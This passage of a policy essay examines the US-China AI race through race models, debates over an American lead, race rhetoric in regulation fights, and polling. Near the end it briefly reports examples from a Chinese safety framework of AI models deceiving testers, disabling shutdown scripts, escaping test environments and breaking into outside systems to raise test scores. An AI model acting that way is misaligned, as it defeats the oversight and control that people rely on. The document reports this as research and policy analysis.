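With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.4. At an enmity of 0.2, the leader can be completely safe, because the follower expects a payoff of 0.8 whether it overtakes or not and so gains nothing by taking the risk. The table also includes a smaller and a larger lead.

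| Enmity | Leader's safety with a lead of 0.1 | With a lead of 0.2 | With a lead of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Supporters of the entente strategy can point out that, along any row, a larger lead never makes the leader less safe and usually makes it safer. Critics can reply that, down any column, greater enmity usually makes the leader less safe and never safer. A policy that doubled the lead from 0.1 to 0.2 but also doubled enmity from 0.5 to 1 would leave safety unchanged at 0.2. Chip controls therefore make the United States safer only if they widen its lead by a larger proportion than they increase hostility.

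The model gives all teams the same enmity, but only the follower's appears in the inequality. If the United States is ahead, its safety depends on how much China fears an American victory, not on how much Americans fear China. A speech about the dangers of Chinese AI could still do harm if it convinced people in China that Americans would use a victory against them.

Some people in China seem to fear this. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* describes a September 2026 blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Liu wrote that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be no less serious than Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, and gave this as a reason for staying at DeepSeek. One viral post doesn't show how hostile China's government is, but readers' comments were overwhelmingly supportive. According to ChinaTalk, Liu probably saw the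 comparison as a fair rebuke for Amodei's accusations against the Chinese system. If so, American rhetoric had helped produce the hostility.

Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for the average chance of disaster when nobody can choose the size of the lead. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1 and everyone can see the results, two teams with an enmity of 1 have a 67 percent chance of disaster. Halving the enmity reduces the chance to 42 percent, while having five teams with an enmity of 1 raises it to 83 percent.

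The effect of having more teams also applies to the race inside the United States. A large American lead over China does little to make OpenAI more cautious if Anthropic is six weeks behind it. Amodei's proposal for companies in democratic countries to coordinate is partly an attempt to make several teams act more like one, and Armstrong and colleagues similarly recommend encouraging teams to merge. But competitors that agree to slow down may break the law, so Amodei says some of this coordination would need government support.

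Knowing more about the rival can make the race more dangerous. In a model of two teams with full enmity, the chance of disaster is 50 percent if neither knows anyone's capability, including its own, and 67 percent if both know everything. A team that learns it is only slightly behind has more reason to take risks. This result counts against openness between governments, although secrecy can also make it harder to build trust and reach an agreement, according to the same paper.

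All these figures depend on large simplifications. The model has only one round, so the two sides can't learn from a minor accident and be more careful next time. It has one winner, and the loser gets only whatever the winner's success is worth to it. Enmity is fixed before the race begins, although the paper suggests reducing it by sharing discoveries and working on joint projects. Nobody has measured the enmity between Washington and Beijing on the model's scale. The model is useful for seeing whether a change would raise or lower the risk, but it can't give the probability of a real disaster.

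### Whether the race has a finish line

*AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Trump has said "whoever wins AI wins". Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, disputes this in *The Myth of the AI Race* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026). He thinks the Trump administration wrongly treats AI as a contest with one finish line and one winner, when the United States and China are following different paths to leadership.

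Kahl and Mitre counted at least five AI races in an earlier article, *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*. A country can be first to invent a system and still be slow to get it into its army or its economy, or fail to persuade other countries to buy it. If an American laboratory built the best model in the world in March, but Chinese factories and ministries were using a slightly weaker one everywhere by December, it would be hard to say who had won.

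Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in the best models would turn into military domination. Military power also depends on factories, energy, engineers, minerals and allies. Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology quoted by the Lowy Institute, is likewise skeptical of a decisive advantage but not of AI itself. He wants the United States to build more power plants, revive manufacturing and get companies to use AI. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, go further and conclude that the contest isn't a race and isn't worth pursuing.

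Katzke and Futerman instead grant that superintelligence might be decisive and work out what that would require. The jump in military power would have to be very sudden, since a slow improvement would give other states time to keep up or interfere. It would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence. China could be years behind in AI and still destroy American cities, unless the American system could reliably find and disable China's missiles before launch.

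Defenders of the entente strategy have a good answer to the objection that it depends on a sudden advance. If AI is now improving AI, as Amodei says it has begun to do, a lead of a few months could grow instead of shrinking. A country whose model designs a better successor in June can use that successor in July, and its rival falls further behind with each generation. Leading in research would then matter more than one would expect from counting factories.

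The rapid progress that would make a lead decisive would also leave the least time to use it safely, which is a problem for the strategy of gaining a lead first. Katzke and Futerman point out that the faster capabilities grow, the harder the system becomes to control, because safety methods that work on one generation may fail on a much more powerful one and there is little time to invent new ones. Slower progress would allow more time, but it would also make coming second less catastrophic.

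A false belief that the AI race has a finish line could also do damage. A 2019 article in Foreign Affairs argued that each country was endangered less by falling behind than by a perceived race that pushed everyone to deploy unsafe systems. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Biden restricted chips partly because of fear that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence would gain irreversible dominance, and, as the title suggests, industry had helped promote the race.

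### Power inside the winning democracy

Most critics of the strategy do not claim that Chinese dominance would be harmless. Katzke and Futerman agree that a world led by a liberal, democratic United States would be better than one led by China or Russia, but they doubt whether the United States would still be a liberal democracy after it won.

If a superintelligence could overpower the Chinese army, it could presumably overpower Congress too. The small group that controlled it, whether a company, a project leader and their staff, or part of the national security establishment, would have an enormous advantage over the rest of the country. Today a president who wanted to stay in office illegally would need thousands of soldiers and officials to cooperate, and many of them might refuse. AI agents could do much of that work without refusing. Katzke and Futerman therefore argue that such a system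 would need to follow moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions.

A race makes it harder to settle what those principles are. A project trying to stay ahead of China would work quickly and in secret, so voters and most legislators would have no say in how its builders designed the system or whom it obeyed.

Amodei partly agrees. In January he named AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, though he found this awkward to say as the head of one. Kumari reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also warned of too much power in the hands of one person or company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, concludes that the public should stop entrusting executives such as Amodei with so much power. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning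 that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public.

Supporters can reply that some chance of accountability is better than none. American courts, elections and newspapers might fail to restrain the owner of a superintelligence, but they would start with some power to do so. Chinese citizens can't appeal to an independent court or vote out the party. This reply seems right, so the objection weakens the case for preferring an American victory to a Chinese one but doesn't reverse it. How much it weakens the case depends on the state of American institutions, which V-Dem and Freedom House both rated lower in 2025 than the year before.

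The objection also affects what a government should do first. If democratic control is the reason for preferring an American victory, the strategy needs controls on the project's own leaders as much as it needs chips and data centers. Amodei's red lines are a step toward such controls, but publishing them in an essay doesn't stop a government from crossing them. His embedded evaluators would watch the companies, so someone else would have to watch a president who used the companies' models.

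### How long a lead would last

A state could also lose its lead if its models were stolen, and Katzke and Futerman expect other states to try. The Soviet Union obtained important information even from the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb. A state could isolate its computers from outside networks and keep its researchers under surveillance, but some of the best researchers would probably refuse to work that way. Gathering the whole project at a few guarded sites would also make it easier to destroy in one attack.

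Rivals don't need to steal models that developers publish. DeepSeek releases its models openly, and Liu presents this as a way to prevent a few American companies from controlling the most advanced AI. By early 2025, DeepSeek had changed Amodei's view of the competition. He told ChinaTalk that three to five companies in the United States had been able to make models at or near the frontier, and that one in China now could too. KPBS reported that by September 2026 some Chinese models were, by some measures, as capable as American ones and often cheaper to use. That month, the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling American models, and China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless.

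Supporters of the strategy answer that models are only part of a lead. A published model gives anyone its current abilities, but training its successor and running thousands of copies at once both take computing power. That is why Amodei said DeepSeek's releases made export controls more important, and why Anthropic bases its case on computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that America has ten times as much computing power as China. One good open model would not erase an advantage of that size, but the advantage could shrink if developers learned to do more with fewer chips. It also gives little protection against people who need only today's abilities to do harm.

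The most dangerous way to lose a lead is through a rival's attack. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made a sabotage argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a few months after Katzke and Futerman made a similar one. If superintelligence would put China at America's mercy, the Chinese government would have reason to stop the American project before it finished, and Amodei's phrase about an "eternal 1991" would not reassure the officials deciding whether to do so. They might use a cyberattack or conventional weapons, and hope that the war stayed limited.

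This leaves the leader in a difficult position. If rivals can steal its work, they keep up. If they can't, they have a stronger motive for an attack. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid a serious risk of war:

- The rival doesn't understand what superintelligence would mean, in which case it probably isn't racing and there is less need to race against it.
- The leader hides how far it has got, which is unlikely for a project that needs huge data centers and a great deal of electricity.
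- The rival believes it may still win, which requires a race so close that the leader has no time to spare for safety.

They also cite a war game in which states that were behind in such a race regularly went to war with the leader. This is weak evidence of what presidents would do, because the players knew it was a game. A real government would have to decide when the American project was close enough to completion to justify an attack that might bring nuclear retaliation. It might also doubt that superintelligence was coming at all. These uncertainties make sabotage less likely than it would be in theory, but they apply just as much to the claim that the first state to finish will dominate the rest.

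### What a lead would buy

If democracies gain a lead and keep it, they still have to use it, and one way is to take more time over safety. A country twelve months ahead could spend six months testing its models and still be in front, but it could not do this every year unless it kept rebuilding the lead. As Kumari notes, Amodei acknowledges that the size of the American lead limits how far companies in democratic countries can slow down. The extra year or two he hopes for may therefore be more than the American lead allows.

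Modest precautions would reduce a lead much less. Astral Codex Ten estimates that concrete safety demands would affect the race with China by perhaps 1 or 2 percent, which is almost nothing compared with a tenfold advantage in computing power. The estimate is rough, but it counts against the common claim that any safety rule would hand victory to China. It doesn't cover a long pause, which most of its advocates would want only if China paused too.

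The other use of a lead is bargaining. A state that is behind may accept limits in return for access to technology, or because it fears falling further behind. But Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to threaten trade restrictions that would slow China's progress, and to use that threat to get both sides to slow down. A lead helps in that negotiation only if the United States is willing to give up part of it.

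Governments find it hard to negotiate when they are ahead. Advisers would tell a president with a three-year lead that there was no need to bargain, and one with a three-month lead that bargaining was too risky. The strategy's supporters have not said how large a lead would be enough, so a government could always put off negotiating until the next generation of chips. Chinese leaders would see little difference between a promise to negotiate later and a plan to win.

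How supporters talk while they build the lead also affects what they can do with it. A government whose own experts describe the other side as a mortal threat will have more trouble defending a compromise at home. In a letter to Singapore's The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser made a stronger claim, that it was unrealistic to expect China at the negotiating table after Amodei had called it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". That overstates the effect of words, since Chinese officials were in talks with Bessent only days after Amodei's essay appeared.

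### Whether a worse winner justifies a race

People who agree that a Chinese victory would be worse than an American one can still disagree about whether to race, because some think racing risks an outcome worse than losing. During the Second World War, the physicist Arthur Compton wanted the Allies to win, but when he discussed the possibility that the first atomic test would set fire to the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

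Katzke and Futerman give an example that separates the two judgments. Suppose the United States is about to build a superintelligence and estimates a 10 percent chance of losing control of it, which would kill everyone. If it holds back, it estimates a 20 percent chance that China will build one instead. An American government that considers Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction will go ahead, because 10 percent is the smaller risk.

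Now suppose an American official thinks Chinese dominance would be 40 percent as bad as extinction, and that China would also have a 10 percent chance of losing control. If the United States holds back, the expected loss is 20 percent of (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4), or 9.2 percent, slightly less than the 10 percent from going ahead. The official should therefore hold back even without a promise from Beijing, despite strongly preferring American power to Chinese power.

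Promises could matter more than opinions about the Chinese Communist Party. Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, but to race if the other races. In their example, each side gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will do the same.

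A supporter of the entente strategy would dispute the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If the only country to build superintelligence gained lasting dominance and kept control of the system, its payoff might be 12, and it would race even if it fully trusted its rival. The race would then be a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman put the payoff low because they think the lone racer would still face war, loss of control or the end of its own democracy. The dispute is therefore largely about how dangerous superintelligence would be to the country that built it, and even complete agreement about China might not settle it.

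The 20 percent chance of China going ahead in the earlier example also depends partly on what the two governments do. If an agreement that the United States could check reduced that chance to 5 percent, even an American who considered Chinese dominance as bad as extinction would have reason to hold back.

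## What the language of a race against autocracy does to policy

In the race model, language that makes Beijing more afraid of losing can make the race more dangerous. The same language is also used at home, where legislators deciding whether AI companies must test their models often hear that China isn't waiting.

### From a contest of systems to a race for dominance

American officials began to worry about an AI race in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, Sam Altman sought billions of dollars in federal money for OpenAI by warning intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" to build artificial general intelligence, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer recounts. One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch.

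The National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body created by Congress and chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, gave the race official standing. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* quotes the commissioners' 2021 warning that without action the United States would "likely lose its leadership position in AI to China in the next decade". They asked for tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment and five times as much Pentagon spending on AI. They also called the race a contest of values, pointing to China's use of AI on its own people.

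Joe Biden put the difference between political systems at the center of his foreign policy. At his first press conference as president, in March 2021, he spoke of a battle between democracies and autocracies, and that December he held a Summit for Democracy. In private, his officials seem to have talked more about the AI race with China than about political systems. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's top officials had come back to China and keeping it from getting ahead in AI.

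The Senate's hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024 also included both regime framing and race framing. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) identifies "AI nationalism" as one theme of those hearings. One speaker complained that China wanted its AI to reinforce the values of the Communist Party. Another remark was about weighing security and abuse against "preserving the U.S. lead in this technology area". Concern about keeping that lead would apply to any rival, whatever its form of government.

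When the Trump administration asked for comments on its planned AI policy in March 2025, OpenAI said it wanted "American-led AI built on democratic principles" to prevail over "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI" (the CCP is the Chinese Communist Party). Its comments mentioned China more than 30 times and in every proposal, including one for looser copyright limits on training data. Google's comments to the same officials were blander, describing a "global AI competition" that policy decisions would settle, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025).

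The White House published its AI Action Plan that July under the title "Winning the Race". It opens by stating that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and adds that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. Unlike OpenAI's argument, this one does not depend on China being an autocracy. The plan's opening is the clearest point at which American policy replaced the language of democracy against autocracy with that of a race for dominance.

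The new wording suited a change in the government's aims. Phenomenal World (2025) describes a shift from protecting the American advantage in chips to exporting the whole "American AI technology stack", which includes chips, data storage and models. A government that hopes to sell to as many countries as possible, including Gulf monarchies, has little reason to use a slogan about democracy.

Regime framing persisted. Vice President Vance warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", a fear about who rules China as well as who wins. But in 2026 Anthropic and its chief executive made the fullest versions of the argument about autocracy. The investor and security specialist Dmitri Alperovitch testified to Congress that whoever had the best models on the best infrastructure would probably win "the 21st century", according to the Washington Examiner's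 *The US-China AI war heats up*.

### Regulation as a gift to China

Race language affects domestic policy most directly when lobbyists argue that a safety rule would help the rival. They say that if American companies must spend months on testing, Chinese companies will use that time to overtake them.

The argument that regulation would help China is older than today's AI models. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about the misuse of Facebook users' data, he warned that restricting American work on facial recognition would cause the country to fall behind Chinese competitors. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* lists later bills that met similar opposition, including a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability.

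In 2024 California legislators passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had paid for a website to tell Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but he said he did so because it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. A year later he signed a lighter law on transparency. The China argument may therefore not have been the reason for the veto.

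The industry then asked Congress to override state laws with a federal one. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Senator Ted Cruz said that month that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" rather than burden developers with European-style rules, and advertisements for the ban warned against letting China get the upper hand, as Arbel and Tokson recount. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

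The campaign continued after that defeat. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI launched a political fund, Leading the Future, that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, and in March 2026 the White House released a national framework that focused on pre-empting state rules, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash*. So far the China argument has helped keep pre-emption on the agenda, but Congress has not passed it.

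Abiri calls the underlying idea the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it depends on three false assumptions: that a lead in AI lasts, that rules slow companies down a lot, and that a country is safer when it moves fast without them. Against the first, he points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. A defender could answer that America's advantage in computing power is larger and more durable, but that would support only the first assumption. Against the second, Abiri cites companies that report clear rules made development easier.

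China has been more aggressive than the United States in adopting AI laws, including requirements for public chatbots, according to Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*. Many of those rules serve purposes other than preventing accidents, but they still slow Chinese companies down. If the United States adopted a testing rule, its developers would be competing against companies that also face regulation.

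Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth took the argument further when he ordered the integration of AI into several military systems, openly accepting a safety risk for the sake of speed. He said that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risks of AI that does not do what people want. If Chinese officers reason the same way, each side will use the other's haste to justify its own.

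### The price of a public meeting

Race language can also make it politically risky to be seen with Chinese experts. In the spring of 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists and called for more international cooperation on AI regulation. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". Doug Kelly, who runs the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, claimed that Chinese propaganda was trying to persuade Americans to stop building data centers, and that lawmakers such as Sanders were "walking right into it". Bessent wrote on X that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard".

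None of this stopped Sanders, who has a safe seat and a long record of ignoring such attacks. A representative in a close district might decline to meet a Chinese scientist because her opponent could use a photograph of the meeting in an advertisement, even though she would learn something useful about how laboratories in Beijing test their models. Nobody can count the meetings that politicians decided not to hold, so the size of this effect is unknown.

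The language of a race seems to have affected researchers less than governments. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, a prize essay, describes how contacts between American and Chinese researchers grew while their governments weren't coordinating on anything. On 10 March 2026, for instance, people from the Safe AI Forum, an American organization, met scholars at Fudan University to compare rules for frontier AI.

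Beijing also discourages contact. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travel to the United States because of security concerns. A Chinese developer invited to a panel in the United States may therefore be unable to attend, regardless of Washington's position.

### Safety advocates in China

Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai when the White House released the Action Plan in July 2025. At one session, a Chinese participant said that the plan's first line, which mentions "global dominance", made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

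If an adviser in Beijing wants laboratories to delay a model until they have tested it for help with making pathogens, an opponent can now cite an official American document and ask why China should slow down while its rival is trying to dominate it. American hawks can quote Chinese hawks in the same way, as Abiri describes.

The evidence for this effect is thin, though. It is largely one remark, relayed by Sacks, from someone with an obvious reason to blame Washington for a lack of progress at home. China's reaction to an earlier American success doesn't fit the pattern very well either. Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, finds that ChatGPT's success made Chinese officials anxious about falling behind and about ideology and the security of the regime, and that China responded by regulating generative AI. Fear of the United States can therefore lead Beijing to add rules as well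 as to drop them. However, the generative AI rules were meant to preserve domestic stability, which is not what the participant in Shanghai was asking for.

Chinese officials apply their own labels to American policy. Before Biden's Summit for Democracy, the Chinese and Russian ambassadors in Washington published a joint article that called it a product of a "Cold War mentality". When the United States restricted chip sales in October 2022, a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman said it wanted to preserve American "hegemony" in science and technology. The Chinese government also disputes what counts as a democracy, and in 2021 it published a white paper that describes China as a democracy that works.

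The Chinese labels describe how the United States behaves abroad rather than how Americans are governed, so they can unite people who disagree about politics. Within China, they make a particular dispute, such as whether an army will use a chip, look like part of a long American effort to hold China down. This makes it easier for the government to ask companies to buy weaker Chinese chips and accept the delay for the sake of self-reliance. It also protects officials from criticism, because a citizen who asks whether an American warning about AI might be correct can seem to be siding with the United States. The word "hegemony" can make a sensible safety proposal sound like a trick in China, much as "authoritarian AI" can in Washington.

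### What the documents show

Much of the research on race language examines what people said and who gained from it. A 2025 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, calls the AI race "the most dangerous fiction". According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), he concluded that US-associated actors had almost entirely constructed the narrative of a Chinese dash for superintelligence. Transformer's account of how Silicon Valley promoted the idea of a race draws on a later paper that he and three co-authors were preparing.

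They find little in China's main policy documents that matches the American story. China's AI+ plan, which covers the use of AI across the economy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, which a serious state effort would require. The chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba say they want AGI, but their companies spend a fraction of what American companies do.

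This is good evidence against the claim that Beijing is publicly committed to a race to superintelligence. It is weaker evidence about what Beijing intends, since a government with a secret project would not announce it. It also doesn't rule out that China is competing in AI. Xi has told his officials to "take the lead and win advantages" in AI, and the AI+ plan calls the technology "a new focus of international competition".

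Evidence that a company profits from race language also doesn't show whether its leaders believe it. Transformer is unusually open about how the interests overlap. Its main funder, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded two of the research organizations that shaped Biden's chip policy.

In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) analyzed 25 American statements from government agencies, technical bodies and the media. They found that some speakers described threats from particular adversaries, while others described risks that the technology creates for everyone. American policy therefore had plenty of language about shared risk, even if adversaries got more attention.

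*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) covers official texts from the United States, the European Union and China between 2023 and 2025. It uses semantic network analysis to map which words tend to occur with terms such as "safety". European texts describe AI as a product to certify, American texts as a system to improve, and Chinese texts as infrastructure for the state and society. If this is right, dropping the word "race" would not be enough for negotiators to understand each other, because they would still attach different ideas to "safety".

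### What Americans tell pollsters

American voters have mixed views on how much it matters to lead in AI, so public demand does not easily explain race language. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that, in a June survey of 3,488 adults, 43 percent thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, 34 percent somewhat important, and 22 percent not too important or not at all. Fifty-four percent of Republicans chose one of the two strongest answers, compared with 34 percent of Democrats, and people over 65 were twice as likely to do so as those under 30. Three times as many Americans thought China was ahead as thought their own country was.

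Americans can want their country to lead in AI and still support oversight. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults. On a scale with a maximum of 10, 72 percent rated American leadership at 6 or higher, and the same share rated their concern about Chinese leadership that high. Monitoring the most capable AI systems received a 6 or higher from 78 percent. Asked whom they would trust to run such systems, respondents most often chose "none of the above". Among those who named someone, more than half chose a partnership, either between countries or between government and business.

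In their regression, each extra point of concern about Chinese dominance raised the odds of choosing the US government, rather than none of the above, by about 14 percent, but had no clear effect on the odds of choosing a multinational partnership. People who worried more about China were therefore not noticeably more hostile to international oversight.

Poll answers change when the question spells out a tradeoff. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that most of the 2,702 registered voters polled by Change Research in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead as a result. But America's New Majority Project, a partisan polling group, asked people for their views before and after they considered the threat of China becoming the leader in AI. Support for developing AI as fast as possible rose by 14 points to 33 percent.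 That is a sizable shift, though two-thirds still did not choose that option, and the poll had no comparison group that answered twice without considering the threat.

Polls tend to produce the answers their sponsors would like. TIME reported in 2024 that voters preferred safety restrictions to outpacing China by 50 percent to 23, citing a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution. The wording of each question also influenced the results. Even so, polls by groups with very different aims found no majority in favor of speed.

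The same partisan group found that 74 percent of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI. This distrust may be a bigger obstacle to a treaty than any wish to win the race. But it is not a fixed objection to dealing with China. In a poll by the conservative group American Compass, taken before the Beijing summit, 66 percent of Americans wanted Trump to seek closer economic cooperation, while 12 percent wanted a hard line. Even those the group counted as China hawks favored cooperation, by 55 percent to 24.

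### Experiments on framing

To show that a phrase changed people's minds, researchers need to give randomly chosen groups different wording and compare their answers, which an ordinary poll doesn't do. The closest experiment on AI is Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe's June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, described in the Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*.

Everyone read that experts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some people then read nothing more. Others read one of three short news articles:

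- An official argued that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China.
- Elon Musk warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning and called for AI that benefits all people.

The researchers then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI even if this made the race worse, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China even if this meant giving up some advantages. Only the Musk article had a clear effect, reducing agreement with more military investment by 27 percent. The nationalist article and the appeal to common humanity barely changed the answers. Answers to the two questions were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05, so many people saw no conflict between arming and cooperating.

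The experiment measured the effect of adding more to a race framing, not the effect of the framing itself, because even the people who read no article had just learned that an arms race was beginning. Its results therefore don't show that race language has no effect on the public. The experiment is also eight years old, and its articles never mentioned democracy or autocracy.

Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, came closer to testing reactions to a partner. In the summer of 2024 they asked 45,135 people in six countries, including the United States and China, to choose between pairs of imaginary agreements. They randomly varied the number of countries taking part, the enforcement, the subject, and who had written the proposal (China, the United States, the European Union, the UN, or India and Brazil together). People in all six countries preferred the UN to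 lead, and the feature they liked most was broad participation. But the results don't isolate the effect of a country's regime, because a German who rejected a Chinese proposal might have been thinking of one-party rule, car exports or the war in Ukraine.

No published experiment appears to have varied only the regime of a partner in an AI safety agreement. The nearest work concerns war. In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013), Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks asked British and American respondents whether they would support a strike on an unnamed country that was developing nuclear weapons. Respondents told that the country was a democracy were substantially less willing to attack it than those told it was not, mainly because they felt less threatened and had stronger moral objections.

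If the label "autocracy" makes a country seem more threatening, an agreement with that country could seem either more necessary or less trustworthy. The strike experiment cannot show which. People also know far more about China than about an unnamed country, so reminding them again that China is authoritarian may have little effect. A direct test would describe the same incident channel to everyone, vary whether the partner holds free elections, and ask separately about the need for the channel and trust in the partner. Ideally, some respondents would be legislators' staff, who have more influence over AI policy than the average voter.

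### Words and interests

Defenders of race language have a reasonable case. The United States and China are competing and might fight over Taiwan, and Chinese citizens can't vote out their government. An official who avoided saying so would be less honest and might also get less done. "There's an open secret in DC: attach the word China to anything," Samm Sacks told Transformer, and it will pass. Some of the measures that passed have some safety value. The commission that warned of losing leadership in 2021 also asked for controls on chipmaking equipment, and the government adopted controls the next year. A law requiring laboratories to protect their models from theft would probably win more votes as a defense against Chinese spies than as a precaution against accidents.

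It is harder to tell whether the language of a race shapes policies or is only used to justify them. One reason to suspect the latter is that people cite the race in support of almost any policy.

| Who invoked the race | What they wanted |
|---|---|
| Biden officials and Anthropic | Tighter limits on selling chips to China |
| Nvidia | Fewer limits, so that the world runs on American technology |
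| OpenAI | More data centers and looser copyright rules |
| American Edge Project | No patchwork of state AI laws |

Belief in a race does not by itself determine policy, since Anthropic and Nvidia share that belief but reached opposite conclusions about selling chips to Chinese companies. Their conclusions fit their businesses, because Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with the companies that would buy them. National strength can also be an argument for more regulation. The AI Now Institute (2025) points out that a Biden order on competition treated a competitive technology industry, rather than a few large, protected companies, as the best way to serve the national interest.

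Interests don't explain everything, though. Biden's officials had no chips to sell, and reporters heard the same worry about China in private that the administration expressed more politely in public, which suggests the worry was sincere. By the same test, if company staff dismissed the Chinese threat as a joke in internal emails, it would be fair to call their companies' public warnings a pretext.

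Researchers could also separate the effect of language from the effect of interests by checking whether companies' language changed when their interests did, or by comparing drafts of a bill from before and after a lobbying campaign about China. If similar bills did equally well in states with and without such advertisements, the advertisements probably mattered little. The Senate's 99-to-1 vote already shows that the China argument can lose badly when enough other groups, such as state governments, oppose it.

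Bessent's language and his policy did not change together in 2026. In the same week that Transformer described his post against foreign standard-setting, the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering official AI talks that he would lead. In June he was still warning about China getting ahead, but by September he was agreeing to a dialogue. The alarm over Mythos seems to have changed his mind about talks before his language changed.

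Bessent's harsh words about China evidently did not prevent him from negotiating, and they may have helped. Few Republicans could accuse him of being soft on China after he had spent months warning about it, but Sanders had no such protection. Engaging with China looked like "schmoozing" when a left-wing senator did it, but was treated as government business when the Treasury Secretary did. Race language therefore probably has less effect on whether the United States talks to China than on which Americans can suggest it without political damage.

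## What Chinese authorities mean by AI safety, and the fear of aiding repression

Even officials who avoid the language of a race can misunderstand each other when they discuss AI safety, because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". It can refer to protection from accidents or from attacks, and translators have to choose one English word. For example, anquan appears in the name of the committee that writes China's main guidance on AI risks and in the title of that guidance. The official English uses "Cybersecurity" in the committee's name and "Safety" in the title.

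That committee is the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, or TC260, which the Carnegie Endowment calls China's most influential AI standards body. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, guides its work. The latest version of TC260's guidance, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), uses *anquan* for dangers that an American government would probably divide among several agencies.

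| What is in danger | Examples from the framework |
|---|---|
| Human control over AI | Models that deceive testers, disable a shutdown script or break out of a test environment |
| Government control over information | Bad training data, or an attack on the model, that leads it to produce "illegal information" |
| China's supply of technology | Foreign export controls that cut off chips, software and services |

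The framework takes loss of control of AI seriously. It mentions models that broke into real outside systems to improve their test scores, which sounds like the Hugging Face attack. Its preface warns that AI shows signs of improving itself, perhaps faster than people can foresee or control. Its tone is very different from the one Americans reported at the Geneva talks in 2024.

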